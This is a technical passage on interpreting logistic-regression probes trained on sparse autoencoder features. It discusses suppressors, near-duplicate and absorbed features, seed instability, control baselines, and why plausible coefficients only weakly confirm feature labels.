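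$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.25 & 2.25 \\ 2.25 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output also has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). "Positive words" rises with the output and "happy plot" doesn't.

Haufe and colleagues tested how much this matters with more channels by simulating 100 datasets of 64 channels each. Some channels contained a signal, others a stronger disturbance, and a few contained both. They fitted logistic regressions and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 with no penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The correction raised all three to between 0.96 and 0.99.

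An L1 penalty therefore shortens the list but doesn't solve the problem. The classifiers also put large weights on one group of channels without any signal in repetition after repetition. A significance test would have confirmed that those weights differed from zero, but they were nonzero only because the classifier used them to remove the disturbance.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a case in which the correction removes suppressors completely. Linear discriminant analysis, an older relative of logistic regression, has the weights

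$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average feature values in the two classes. Multiplying by Σ leaves μ₊ − μ₋, the difference in class means. For a penalised logistic regression on SAE features this is only approximately true, but it means that a ranking by pattern will often resemble the ranking by class means that researchers use to select features in the first place. It also suggests one reason why the two top-20 lists of Gallifant and colleagues, one by class means and one from the probe, came to differ: they measure different things, and neither needs to be faulty.

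Patterns can't separate features that vary together. If enthusiastic reviewers use more exclamation marks, an exclamation-mark feature will have a large pattern value even if the probe gives it no weight. A pattern also describes the probe's output, so it isn't worth interpreting if the probe predicts badly.

### Near-duplicate features

Suppose two features, "praise" and "acclaim", have identical activations. The predictions then depend only on the sum of their coefficients. If the best sum is 1, the probe could use 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1.

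An L1 penalty adds up absolute values, so it is the same whether the weight is all on acclaim, all on praise or split evenly between them. Real near-duplicates differ slightly, and chance details of the training data can determine which one keeps the weight. A reader might then conclude that acclaim matters and praise doesn't. An L2 penalty adds up squares, so it is smallest for the even split (0.5 rather than 1). Both features then stay in the probe, but each looks half as important as the concept they share.

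Shen's enrolment probe contains a group of this kind. Three of its ten largest coefficients belong to "feasibility study design with no formal statistical assumptions", "pilot study label" and "trials labelled feasibility or pilot". Each is present in 10% to 12% of protocols and lowers the estimate by about a fifth. Together, they halve the estimate for a protocol that has all three (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.50). No other feature has an effect nearly that large, so a single "pilot study" feature would probably have had the largest coefficient by far. About 15% of the names in Shen's vocabulary are near-duplicates.

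Related features can also have coefficients with opposite signs. One protocol for a rectal cancer trial required "stage II and III adenocarcinoma". That passage activated "specific tumor stage or grade criteria", which multiplies the odds of early termination by 1.25, and "severe or advanced disease severity criteria", which multiplies them by 0.70. Together, the two features multiply the odds by about 0.88, which slightly favours completion. Someone who read only the tumour-stage label would think the passage raised the odds of termination.

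The more evenly a probe spreads its weight, the less useful its top features are as an explanation. Shen also fitted a probe with an L2 penalty to the full activation values. Its balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) on trial completion was 69.3%, compared with 64.8% for the L1 probe on binary features. But its five largest contributions made up only 2% to 3% of a prediction, whereas the L1 probe's top five features made up 38% of the total absolute weight of the features present in an average protocol. Shen therefore used the L1 probe for explanations, although it was less accurate.

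### Splitting and absorption

Groups of related features are common in SAEs because of how SAEs learn. *A is for Absorption* studied this using the task of recognising a word's first letter, mostly with SAEs for Gemma 2.

One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for words with a lowercase "l" and another for words with an uppercase "L", which is an example of feature splitting. To detect splitting, the researchers trained probes on one feature, then two, then three and so on, and measured each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. They counted a split if adding a feature raised the score by more than 0.03. For L the score jumped with the second feature, while for N it stayed about the same.

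Splitting a feature affects coefficients differently from duplicating it. Suppose praise adds 1.5 to the log-odds and is present in 40% of reviews. If an SAE splits it into ten features that are never active together, such as praise for acting and praise for music, each can still have a coefficient of 1.5. But each is present in only 4% of reviews, so its standardised coefficient is 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the undivided feature. Removing any one of the ten would reduce accuracy only slightly. A strong L1 penalty might set several of their coefficients to zero, because each feature improves the predictions on too few reviews to outweigh the penalty.

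Absorption is harder to notice. The same study found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead. The "short" feature had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction. That part was about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active on the word, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. The ablation had no significant effect when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature beforehand.

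Absorption happens because SAEs are trained to keep few features active. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE without absorption would need two active features for it, one for the word and one for the letter. If the "short" feature also includes the information about the letter, one active feature is enough for an equally accurate reconstruction. The researchers reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's version of the more general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present.

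In a review probe, absorption can make an irrelevant detail look important. Suppose praise adds 1.5 to the log-odds, whether or not it is for the acting. With separate features for "praise" and "acting", the coefficients would be 1.5 and 0. If the acting feature absorbs praise, it responds only to praise for acting, and the "praise" feature does not respond to that praise. The probe then has to give both features 1.5 to make the same predictions. If the acting feature is still labelled "acting", someone reading the list of coefficients may conclude that reviewers who mention acting tend to like the film.

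*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Newer designs haven't eliminated such errors. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, many of them in hierarchies like "dog" and "golden retriever". They trained five types of SAE on these activations, and none recovered the features perfectly. The data was designed to satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, so SAEs are unlikely to do better on real language models.

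### Other samples and other SAEs

A coefficient can also change when the data do. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and a feature is present in 9 of the positive reviews and 1 of the negative ones. In a probe that uses only this feature and has no penalty, its coefficient is about 2.2. If one more negative review had the feature, the coefficient would be about 1.5. If the sample had left out the one negative review with the feature, the coefficient would have no finite best value. A rare feature's place near the top of a list may therefore depend on one or two reviews.

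Correlated features make weights unstable even when the features are common. Haufe and colleagues found that weights varied much more between simulated datasets than patterns did. They often saw the same in practice, when recordings of one person in one session produced considerably different weights but similar patterns.

The SAE is another source of variation, because its training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). With a TopK SAE that keeps 64 features active, 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were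 unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model across three seeds. About 64% of the features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were, and only 3% when 256 were. They also cite an earlier comparison of two SAEs on Llama 3 8B, which shared 30% of their features.

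Gerasimov and colleagues found that although the individual unstable features changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they aren't simply noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same floor plan with different pairs of axes and get different coordinates for the same rooms. Probes on two SAEs could likewise make almost identical predictions with coefficients on different features, and the labels of those features might lead a reader to different explanations.

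Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that probe accuracy is a poor measure of whether SAEs have learned the same features. They compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2, the share of features with a strict match in the larger run rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, while the accuracy of single-feature probes barely changed.

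Probes on two SAEs can have different coefficients even when the SAEs' feature directions match, because a probe reads the features' activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have exactly the same feature directions and reconstruct their inputs equally well but activate different features on the same input. For example, suppose an SAE has directions for "praise", "acting" and "praise for acting", and the third is close to the sum of the other two. One encoder might represent "a superb performance" with the combined feature and another with the two separate ones. The paper proposes changes to the SAE that reduce this ambiguity.

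All these figures describe whole SAEs, and the features at the top of a probe may be more reliable than average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features were rarer and more often tied to spelling, capitals or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. A probe for topic may therefore depend on mostly stable features, but one that detects formatting or AI-written text could depend more on unstable ones.

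### Checks and remedies

The simplest check on a list of coefficients is the bootstrap. Researchers sample the texts with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, then repeat the whole procedure on it, including feature selection. They do this perhaps 100 times and report how often each feature had a nonzero coefficient and how often its sign was the same. If "praise" has a nonzero coefficient in 97 of 100 runs and "best film ever" in 31, the second label deserves much less attention, however large its original coefficient was.

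Near-duplicates can make these frequencies look too low. If "praise" survives in 52 runs and "acclaim" in 47, but at least one of them survives in 99, the concept is stable and only the choice of feature is arbitrary. It helps to group features whose activations are highly correlated and report results for each group. A group's contribution to a text is the sum of its members' contributions, and its importance is the accuracy lost when all its members are removed together. For Shen's three pilot-study features, this would give one large effect instead of three moderate ones. Correlation won't find the pieces of a split concept that are never active together, so someone also has to look for related labels or similar directions.

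*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* used a method called knockoffs to limit the number of features selected by chance. The method gives each feature a random decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the target. An L1-penalised probe is then trained on the features and decoys together, and a feature passes only if its coefficient exceeds its decoy's by a large enough margin. The margin is set so that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries. For film-review sentiment, 129 of 512 features passed. One of the strongest was active on only 5% of the inputs, so a filter that kept only common features would have discarded it.

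A feature can fail because a near-duplicate already supplies the same information, or because there is too little data to detect its effect, so the paper's conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations is too strong. The guarantee also depends on the decoys imitating the features accurately. The paper's decoys came from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas many SAE features are exactly zero on most texts.

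The most direct check on the SAE is to train several with different seeds and compare the labels at the top of each probe, but this takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues used six statistics from a single SAE to predict which features would be stable, with an AUC of 0.87. The best predictor was how similar a feature's direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Features with close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. Features from several SAEs can also be combined. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many seeds, removed duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as an ordinary SAE.

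None of this removes suppressors, whose weights can be large in every sample and with every seed. For them, it is best to print the pattern, or at least the difference in class means, beside each coefficient. Shen does something similar, calculating how often trials with a given feature ended early compared with trials overall. The system passes these differences, but not the probe's weights, to the forecasting model. In the film example, "happy plot" would have a coefficient of −1 and a pattern value of 0, from which the reader could see that the feature corrects another one. A small coefficient with a large pattern value often means that a related feature has most of the weight.

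## Would other inputs predict the task as well as the labelled features?

Suppose a probe on labelled features sorts film reviews with 90% accuracy, and its largest coefficients belong to the features labelled "praise" and "complaint". This accuracy doesn't show that the labels are right, because the probe doesn't use them. If someone shuffled the labels among the features, the accuracy would still be 90%. It also doesn't show that the features are especially good at describing reviews, because simple word counts might work just as well.

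To find out what the features contribute, researchers change one part of the experiment and compare the scores.

| Control | What a similar score would mean |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | The SAE doesn't improve the predictions |
| Bag of words (how often each word occurs) | The task may need only vocabulary |
| SAE features with random directions | The SAE's training matters little for this task |
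| Features from a model with random weights | The language model's training matters little for this task |
| Shuffled targets | The test is faulty |

### Shuffled targets and control tasks

The easiest control is to shuffle the targets among the texts and repeat the whole procedure. The probe should then do no better than guessing on the test texts. If it does better, information about the test texts has probably leaked into the training, often through feature selection. For example, with 100 texts and 16,000 features unrelated to the targets, each active on a random half of the texts, the best feature will match the targets on about 70% of the texts by luck. Choosing and testing the feature on the same 100 texts would therefore give an accuracy of about 70%, but its accuracy on new texts would be about 50%.

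A single shuffle can also score well by chance, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which tested whether probes could predict which countries share a border, repeated the shuffle ten times and averaged the results.

Shuffling doesn't reveal whether a probe has memorised answers for particular words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a different control for this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might be a verb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such a task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

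$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network was so good at memorising, its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

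In review classification each target belongs to a whole text, so a control task needs to assign random targets to something that recurs across texts, such as the film being reviewed. If a dataset has 20 reviews of each film, we could give all reviews of a film the same random target and see how well the probe learns to recognise films. We could also shuffle the real targets among the reviews of each film, which would keep each film's share of positive reviews but break the link between a review's text and its verdict.

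*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning into another run ("patching") will work. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled the targets among states at the same position, the average AUC fell by 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so the original probes had detected more than position.

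Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random targets must be due to the probe alone. Activations that make words easy to recognise also make their random tags easy to memorise. This could be a particular problem with SAE features, because many of them respond to a single word.

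### Raw activations

An SAE computes its features from the raw activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack, but they could make that information easier to use. If one feature responds to praise, a probe on the features might find it from a few examples, whereas a probe on the raw activations has to learn a combination of thousands of numbers.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on their 113 datasets, mainly with activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and up to 1,024 training texts per dataset. Their SAE probes were L1-penalised logistic regressions on 16 or 128 preselected features. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

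- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which predicts from the targets of the most similar training texts
- boosted decision trees
- a small neural network.

Someone who compared so many options on the test data could easily find an SAE probe that seemed to win, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose between methods as a practitioner without the test data would. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest validation AUC and then measured its test AUC, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. An SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower test AUC because a method sometimes gets the best validation score by luck and then does worse on the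 test data.

The researchers expected features to be more useful when the training data were poor. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, classes of very unequal size, and data in which up to half the targets were flipped at random. The SAE probes gave no average gain in any of these conditions.

Ordinary logistic regression on raw activations usually did better than probes on the labelled features when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

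### Why did other studies favour features?

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, reported more encouraging results, which they called preliminary. They trained probes on synthetic prompts to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. With max-pooling over tokens, features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic test sets. Raw activations did slightly better on a test set called "human".

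The largest difference was on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where features had an AUC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. The opposite happened with "living room". The results may differ because of the SAEs, since Bricken and colleagues used one trained on a mix with 90% biology data. A single task isn't enough to show whether features usually still work after translation.

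Bricken and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It predicted the target well, about as well as the probes on features or raw activations. They suggested that the SAE's L1 penalty shrinks feature activations, which leaves traces of every feature in the residual.

Gallifant and colleagues found a clearer advantage for features on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Their probes on binarised features often beat both the last-token activations and TF-IDF, a bag-of-words method that gives more weight to words found in few texts. On toxic comments in several languages, the full set of features had F1 scores of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for the activations and 0.75–0.80 for features preselected by class means. But in tests that included training on one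 language and testing on another, preselected features had a higher average score than the full set, and their scores varied less.

The main problem with this comparison is that the features came from every token, while the raw activations came only from the last. An insult near the start of a long comment contributes directly to the summed features, but a last-token probe can detect it only if the language model has carried that information to the last token.

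Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes using only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes with max-pooling and 128 features beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also pool over tokens, using a method suited to raw activations.

Taking the maximum of each raw activation across tokens works badly. Suppose praise raises the first two activations together. If one token has the values (3, 0) and another has (0, 3), neither shows praise, but the maximums are (3, 3), which looks like strong praise. A praise feature avoids this error because the SAE computes it on each token before pooling. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations for their probes, which probably made the features look better by comparison.

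Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines attention pooling instead. If x_t is the list of activations at token t, the probe's score is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Training sets both v, which measures the evidence at each token, and q, which determines how much each token counts. In "the cast is superb, though I had to queue", such a probe could give nearly all the weight to "superb". Bricken and colleagues had suggested that this kind of pooling might help with both features and raw activations.

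Pooling doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that Gallifant and colleagues examined pooling, and so did Kantamneni and colleagues, but the two studies also used different datasets, features and classifiers. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the task and how features are selected matter. Kantamneni and colleagues found that binarising features didn't help significantly. To find the cause, a study would have to keep the model, layer, data and amount of tuning the same and vary the other choices one at a time.

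*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides part of such a comparison. It averages both features and raw activations over the first 64 tokens of each text, then classifies film reviews, product reviews, news topics and emotions. These are the average accuracies for Gemma 2 9B:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 86.4% |
| 100 selected features | 83.9% |
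| 20 selected features | 79.8% |
| 1 selected feature | 62.7% |
| 20 random features from the SAE | 47.1% |

Guessing at random would give about 35% accuracy. The 20 selected features do far better than 20 random ones, so the selection finds features relevant to the tasks. But those 20, a list short enough to read easily, are 6.6 points less accurate than the raw activations. Across the eight models in the study, raw activations were 1 to 4 points more accurate than 100 features. With 20 features from Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 69.1% when the probe used only the last token instead of pooling across tokens.

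### Single features against single coordinates

A probe on raw activations can combine thousands of numbers, which gives it an advantage over a probe on a few features. If SAE features match concepts better than individual raw activations do, a probe on one feature should predict the task better than a probe on one activation.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* tested this with three small language models on emotions, news topics and film reviews. It compared the best SAE feature for each class with the best raw coordinate, selecting both on the same texts. To get the raw coordinates, the researchers measured the final activations along a standard set of axes, which they calculated from the matrix that turns activations into next-token scores. This required no SAE training. They used SAEs with two levels of sparsity for each model and dataset, making 18 comparisons.

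The raw coordinates had higher AUCs in all 18 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.1838. The smallest difference is negligible, and the comparisons aren't independent, because each raw score appears in two of them. The SAEs had only 1,024 features each, so a larger SAE might well contain a better feature for some classes. Even so, the result shows that a high score for a single feature doesn't establish that the SAE has isolated a concept, since a raw coordinate can score just as highly without anyone knowing what it represents.

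### Random directions

Researchers usually choose the best feature from a very large set. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the features are partly random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, with part of each SAE fixed at its random starting values. In one version, the feature directions were random and the SAE only learned when to activate each feature. In another, each feature responded to a random pattern in the activations, and the SAE only learned the thresholds and the directions used for reconstruction.

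They then chose the best single feature for tasks such as identifying a person's profession or the topic of a news article. In one comparison, accuracy was 0.70 for the fully trained SAE, 0.70 for the SAE with random directions and 0.65 for the SAE with random response patterns, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The gap between trained and partly random SAEs was never more than 0.07 in the main single-feature comparison.

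Korznikov and colleagues conclude that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. A random direction can overlap with the direction for sentiment, and this overlap will persist on new reviews, unlike the chance correlations that shuffled targets expose. A probe that uses such a feature can therefore pass every test on unseen data, even though SAE training never isolated sentiment.

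In a third version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The labels for these features scored 0.88 in a label-only test, almost as high as the 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. However, a direction can stay within this limit and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept. In a stricter test, which used random response patterns, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on single-feature accuracy than on the value of SAE training for producing readable features.

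### Models with random weights

Even a well-trained SAE may find features that the language model didn't learn. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, so that the models could no longer predict text. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and the random models. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels with fuzzing, the label-only test that uses marked tokens.

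The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The gap was wider in smaller models. To check the test, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model random noise in place of each token, with new noise every time. Those scores were close to chance, so the test can detect features without a consistent meaning, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a trained model from a random one.

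The likely reason is that text has plenty of structure before any model processes it. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and even a random network responds to the same word fairly consistently, so an SAE trained on that network can learn a feature for "superb". Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent something more abstract.

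Heap and colleagues didn't train classifiers on these features, but their results imply that a film-review probe on a random model could give a large positive coefficient to "the word superb" and a large negative one to "the word dull". Both labels would be correct and both coefficients would make sense, even though the model had learned nothing about films or opinions. A sensible list of coefficients therefore isn't evidence that the language model has learned a concept. It would be stronger evidence if a probe on the trained model clearly beat both the same probe on a random model and a bag of words.

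Heap and colleagues object to using average label scores as proof that SAEs capture something extra from trained models, but they stress that they aren't claiming SAEs capture nothing extra.

### Are readable features worth having at equal accuracy?

Defenders of SAE probes can reply that, of two equally accurate probes, the one with readable inputs is more useful to anyone who wants to understand its decisions. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that researchers can reuse the same features to explore data before deciding what to predict.

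Researchers can partly interpret a raw-activation probe by running it over a large collection of texts and looking at where it gives the highest scores, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. They note, however, that this reveals only one broad pattern, while an SAE probe can divide the evidence among several features. Many of those features already have labels on sites such as Neuronpedia.

Features also have an advantage when the classifier has to be simple. Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees with at most five levels. Trees trained on features were more accurate than trees trained on raw activations, although both did worse than logistic regression. The researchers suggest using such a tree when ease of understanding matters more than accuracy.

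This reply is weaker if the labels are wrong, because the probe then offers a false explanation, which can be worse than a raw-activation probe's lack of one. It also depends on the alternative, since word counts are readable without labels. If a bag of words is as accurate as the labelled features, it is usually the better choice for explaining the predictions. Features are most useful for tasks where they beat word counts and come close to raw activations. The results of Gallifant and colleagues suggest that detecting toxic comments may be one of these tasks, but their comparison with raw activations would need to be repeated with proper pooling.

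## Does a plausible coefficient show that the label is right?

When a feature labelled "praise" has the largest coefficient in a film-review probe, that is some evidence that the label is right. It is usually weaker evidence than most people think, because the coefficient was calculated without using the label.

### Swapping the labels

To fit a probe, we need the features' activations and the targets. With an L1 penalty, and with each target y written as +1 or −1, the fitted intercept and coefficients are

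$$(\hat b,\hat w)=\arg\min_{b,w}\;\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(b+w\cdot z_i)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where z_i holds the feature activations for review i. The labels appear nowhere in this formula. Swapping the labels "praise" and "names of French towns" would therefore leave not only the probe's accuracy but every coefficient the same. The top line of the list would now be "names of French towns", and anyone reading it would suspect a mistake. That suspicion comes from the reader's knowledge of film reviews, not from the probe. (Labels can influence a probe if researchers use them to choose its features, as Feldman and colleagues did, but they still play no part in the fitting.)

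A large coefficient is therefore evidence for a label only because we would expect it if the label were right. We expect a praise feature to help predict positive reviews, and this feature does, so it may well be a praise feature. But features that represent something else could help too. Similarly, knowing the way around a hospital is some evidence that someone is a doctor, but cleaners and regular patients also know their way around.

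### How much support does a large coefficient give?

How strongly a large coefficient supports a label depends on how much more often large coefficients occur with right labels than with wrong ones. Imagine 100 features labelled "praise", each from a different SAE and film-review probe. Before seeing any coefficients, we think 60 of the labels are right. Suppose a feature with a right label has a large coefficient 45% of the time, and a feature with a wrong label has one 15% of the time.

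| | Large coefficient | Small coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 27 | 33 |
| Wrong label | 6 | 34 |

Of the 33 features with large coefficients, 27 have the right label, which is about 82%. The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.45}{0.15}=1.5\times 3=4.5$$

and odds of 4.5 are a probability of 0.82. The factor of 3 is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 0.6.

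The likelihood ratio depends on what the mislabelled features respond to. If they responded to French towns, few would predict the verdict of a review, and a large coefficient would be strong evidence for the label. But even a wrong label usually has some connection to the passages that activate the feature, so the most likely labelling mistakes are among the hardest to detect from coefficients. For example, features for exclamation marks or advertising language could be mislabelled "praise" and still help predict positive reviews. If 40% of such features had large coefficients, the likelihood ratio would be 0.45/0.40, or about 1.1, and the probability that the label is right would rise only from 0.60 to 0.63.

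Many features can predict even a very specific target. Kantamneni and colleagues listed the eight features whose class means differed most on the task of detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. Used alone, a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms and parlours had a validation AUC of 1.0, but each of the others had at least 0.67. The second best, at 0.92, had a label about technical terms from computing, engineering and science. If the labelling model had mistakenly called that feature "rooms in a house", its high AUC would have made the wrong label look right.

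Ten plausible labels in a list are less than ten times as convincing as one, because the same model usually writes them all from similar passages and can repeat the same mistake. If it tends to describe any enthusiastic text as "praise", several features for enthusiasm could appear near the top of the list labelled "praise" and seem to confirm each other.

### The four combinations

The four cells of the table look like only two on a printed list. These features could all have the label "praise":

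| | Large coefficient | Coefficient near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | It responds to praise and helps the probe | It responds to praise, but a near-duplicate has the weight |
| Wrong label | It responds to exclamation marks, which are more common in positive reviews | It responds to French towns, which don't help the probe |

The list shows which column a feature is in but not which row. A large coefficient makes it more likely that the label is right (the top row), while one near zero makes it more likely that the label is wrong (the bottom row), though only slightly in this example. Of the 67 features with small coefficients, 33 have the right label, so the probability that a label is right falls from 0.60 to 0.49.

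A coefficient near zero can't refute a label on its own because it has other possible causes. The concept may have nothing to do with the task. For example, a feature for French towns should have a coefficient near zero in most film-review probes. If the feature is relevant, the probe may put the weight on a near-duplicate instead. The feature may also be too rare in the dataset to overcome the L1 penalty, or it may be active in the middle of each review but not at the last token, which is the only one the probe uses.

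A "praise" feature that was active equally often in positive and negative reviews would be more worrying, since near-duplicates and penalties can't affect that comparison. Even then, the label might be right, because negative reviews often praise the actors before complaining about the script, or praise an earlier film by the same director.

### Good predictors with odd labels

A large coefficient on an unexpected label is a reason for suspicion, and Kantamneni and colleagues found several similar cases using single-feature probes. For each dataset, they tested 128 preselected features one at a time and had GPT-4o label the one that best predicted the target. They reported AUCs rather than coefficients, but the same reasoning about labels applies. Because each probe used only one feature, suppressors and near-duplicates could not distort the result.

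In a task about identifying Italy, the best feature had an AUC of 0.989 and was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Researchers work in every country, so a feature for their names could hardly separate Italy from the rest of the world this well. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the feature responds to Italian concepts and that the label is wrong. The passages used to label the feature may have contained lists of authors with Italian surnames, in which case the label would describe those passages accurately but not what the feature responds to in them.

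The AUC doesn't prove that "Italian concepts" is the right label either. A feature for Mediterranean countries could score nearly as well if the dataset had few examples from Spain or Greece.

The best feature for detecting clickbait headlines had an AUC of 0.967, and GPT-4o labelled it as mentions of events, activities or items in particular places. The same feature was among the eight in the living-room task, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had labelled it as words about places, attractions and experiences, especially in travel and tourism. Although the two models gave similar labels, neither label would lead a reader to expect the feature to detect clickbait so well, so both probably leave out something important.

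Another task was to predict whether a headline came from the years of the Obama administration. The best feature had an AUC of 0.782, and its label described strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this feature exploited a spurious correlation, whereas in the Italian case they blamed the label. Both judgements are reasonable. Headlines from some years might contain more numbers, and the AUC is low enough to fit such a weak clue. But the AUC can't establish that the label is right, because the feature could respond to something else that differs between the two sets of headlines. Only an examination of its activations would show whether it does.

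A less obvious problem with plausible labels is that people often decide what is plausible after seeing the label. For fake news, the best feature had an AUC of 0.968 and a label about conspiracy theories and secretive organisations. This label makes sense and may well be right, but many people would also have accepted "miracle cures", "celebrity gossip" or "words in capital letters". Finding a label plausible is weaker evidence that it is right when we would have accepted many others.

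### Strong and weak activations

Even a label that perfectly fits the passages it was based on may describe only part of what the probe uses. Labelling models are often given a feature's strongest activations, whereas a probe can use all of them.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much a feature's strongest and weaker activations can differ in a model trained to sort news articles. One feature's strongest activations were on passages about nuclear weapons, such as "the building of atomic bombs". Its weaker activations seemed to concern international conflict in general, and one was on the words "using 'em as weapons" in an article whose correct topic was Business. Another feature's strongest activations were about the Space Shuttle. Some of its weaker ones were about other spacecraft, but one was on "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space, and another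 was on the name of the USS Enterprise, an aircraft carrier that shares its name with a Space Shuttle. The paper describes this pattern as common.

Weak activations can matter more to a probe than strong ones because there are usually more of them. Imagine a feature labelled "nuclear weapons" in a probe that separates World news from other topics. Articles about nuclear weapons activate it at 5, and they make up 1% of World articles and none of the others. Articles about other conflicts activate it at 1.8, and they make up 20% of World articles and 2% of the others. The difference in class means is then

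$$0.01\times 5+(0.20-0.02)\times 1.8=0.05+0.324$$

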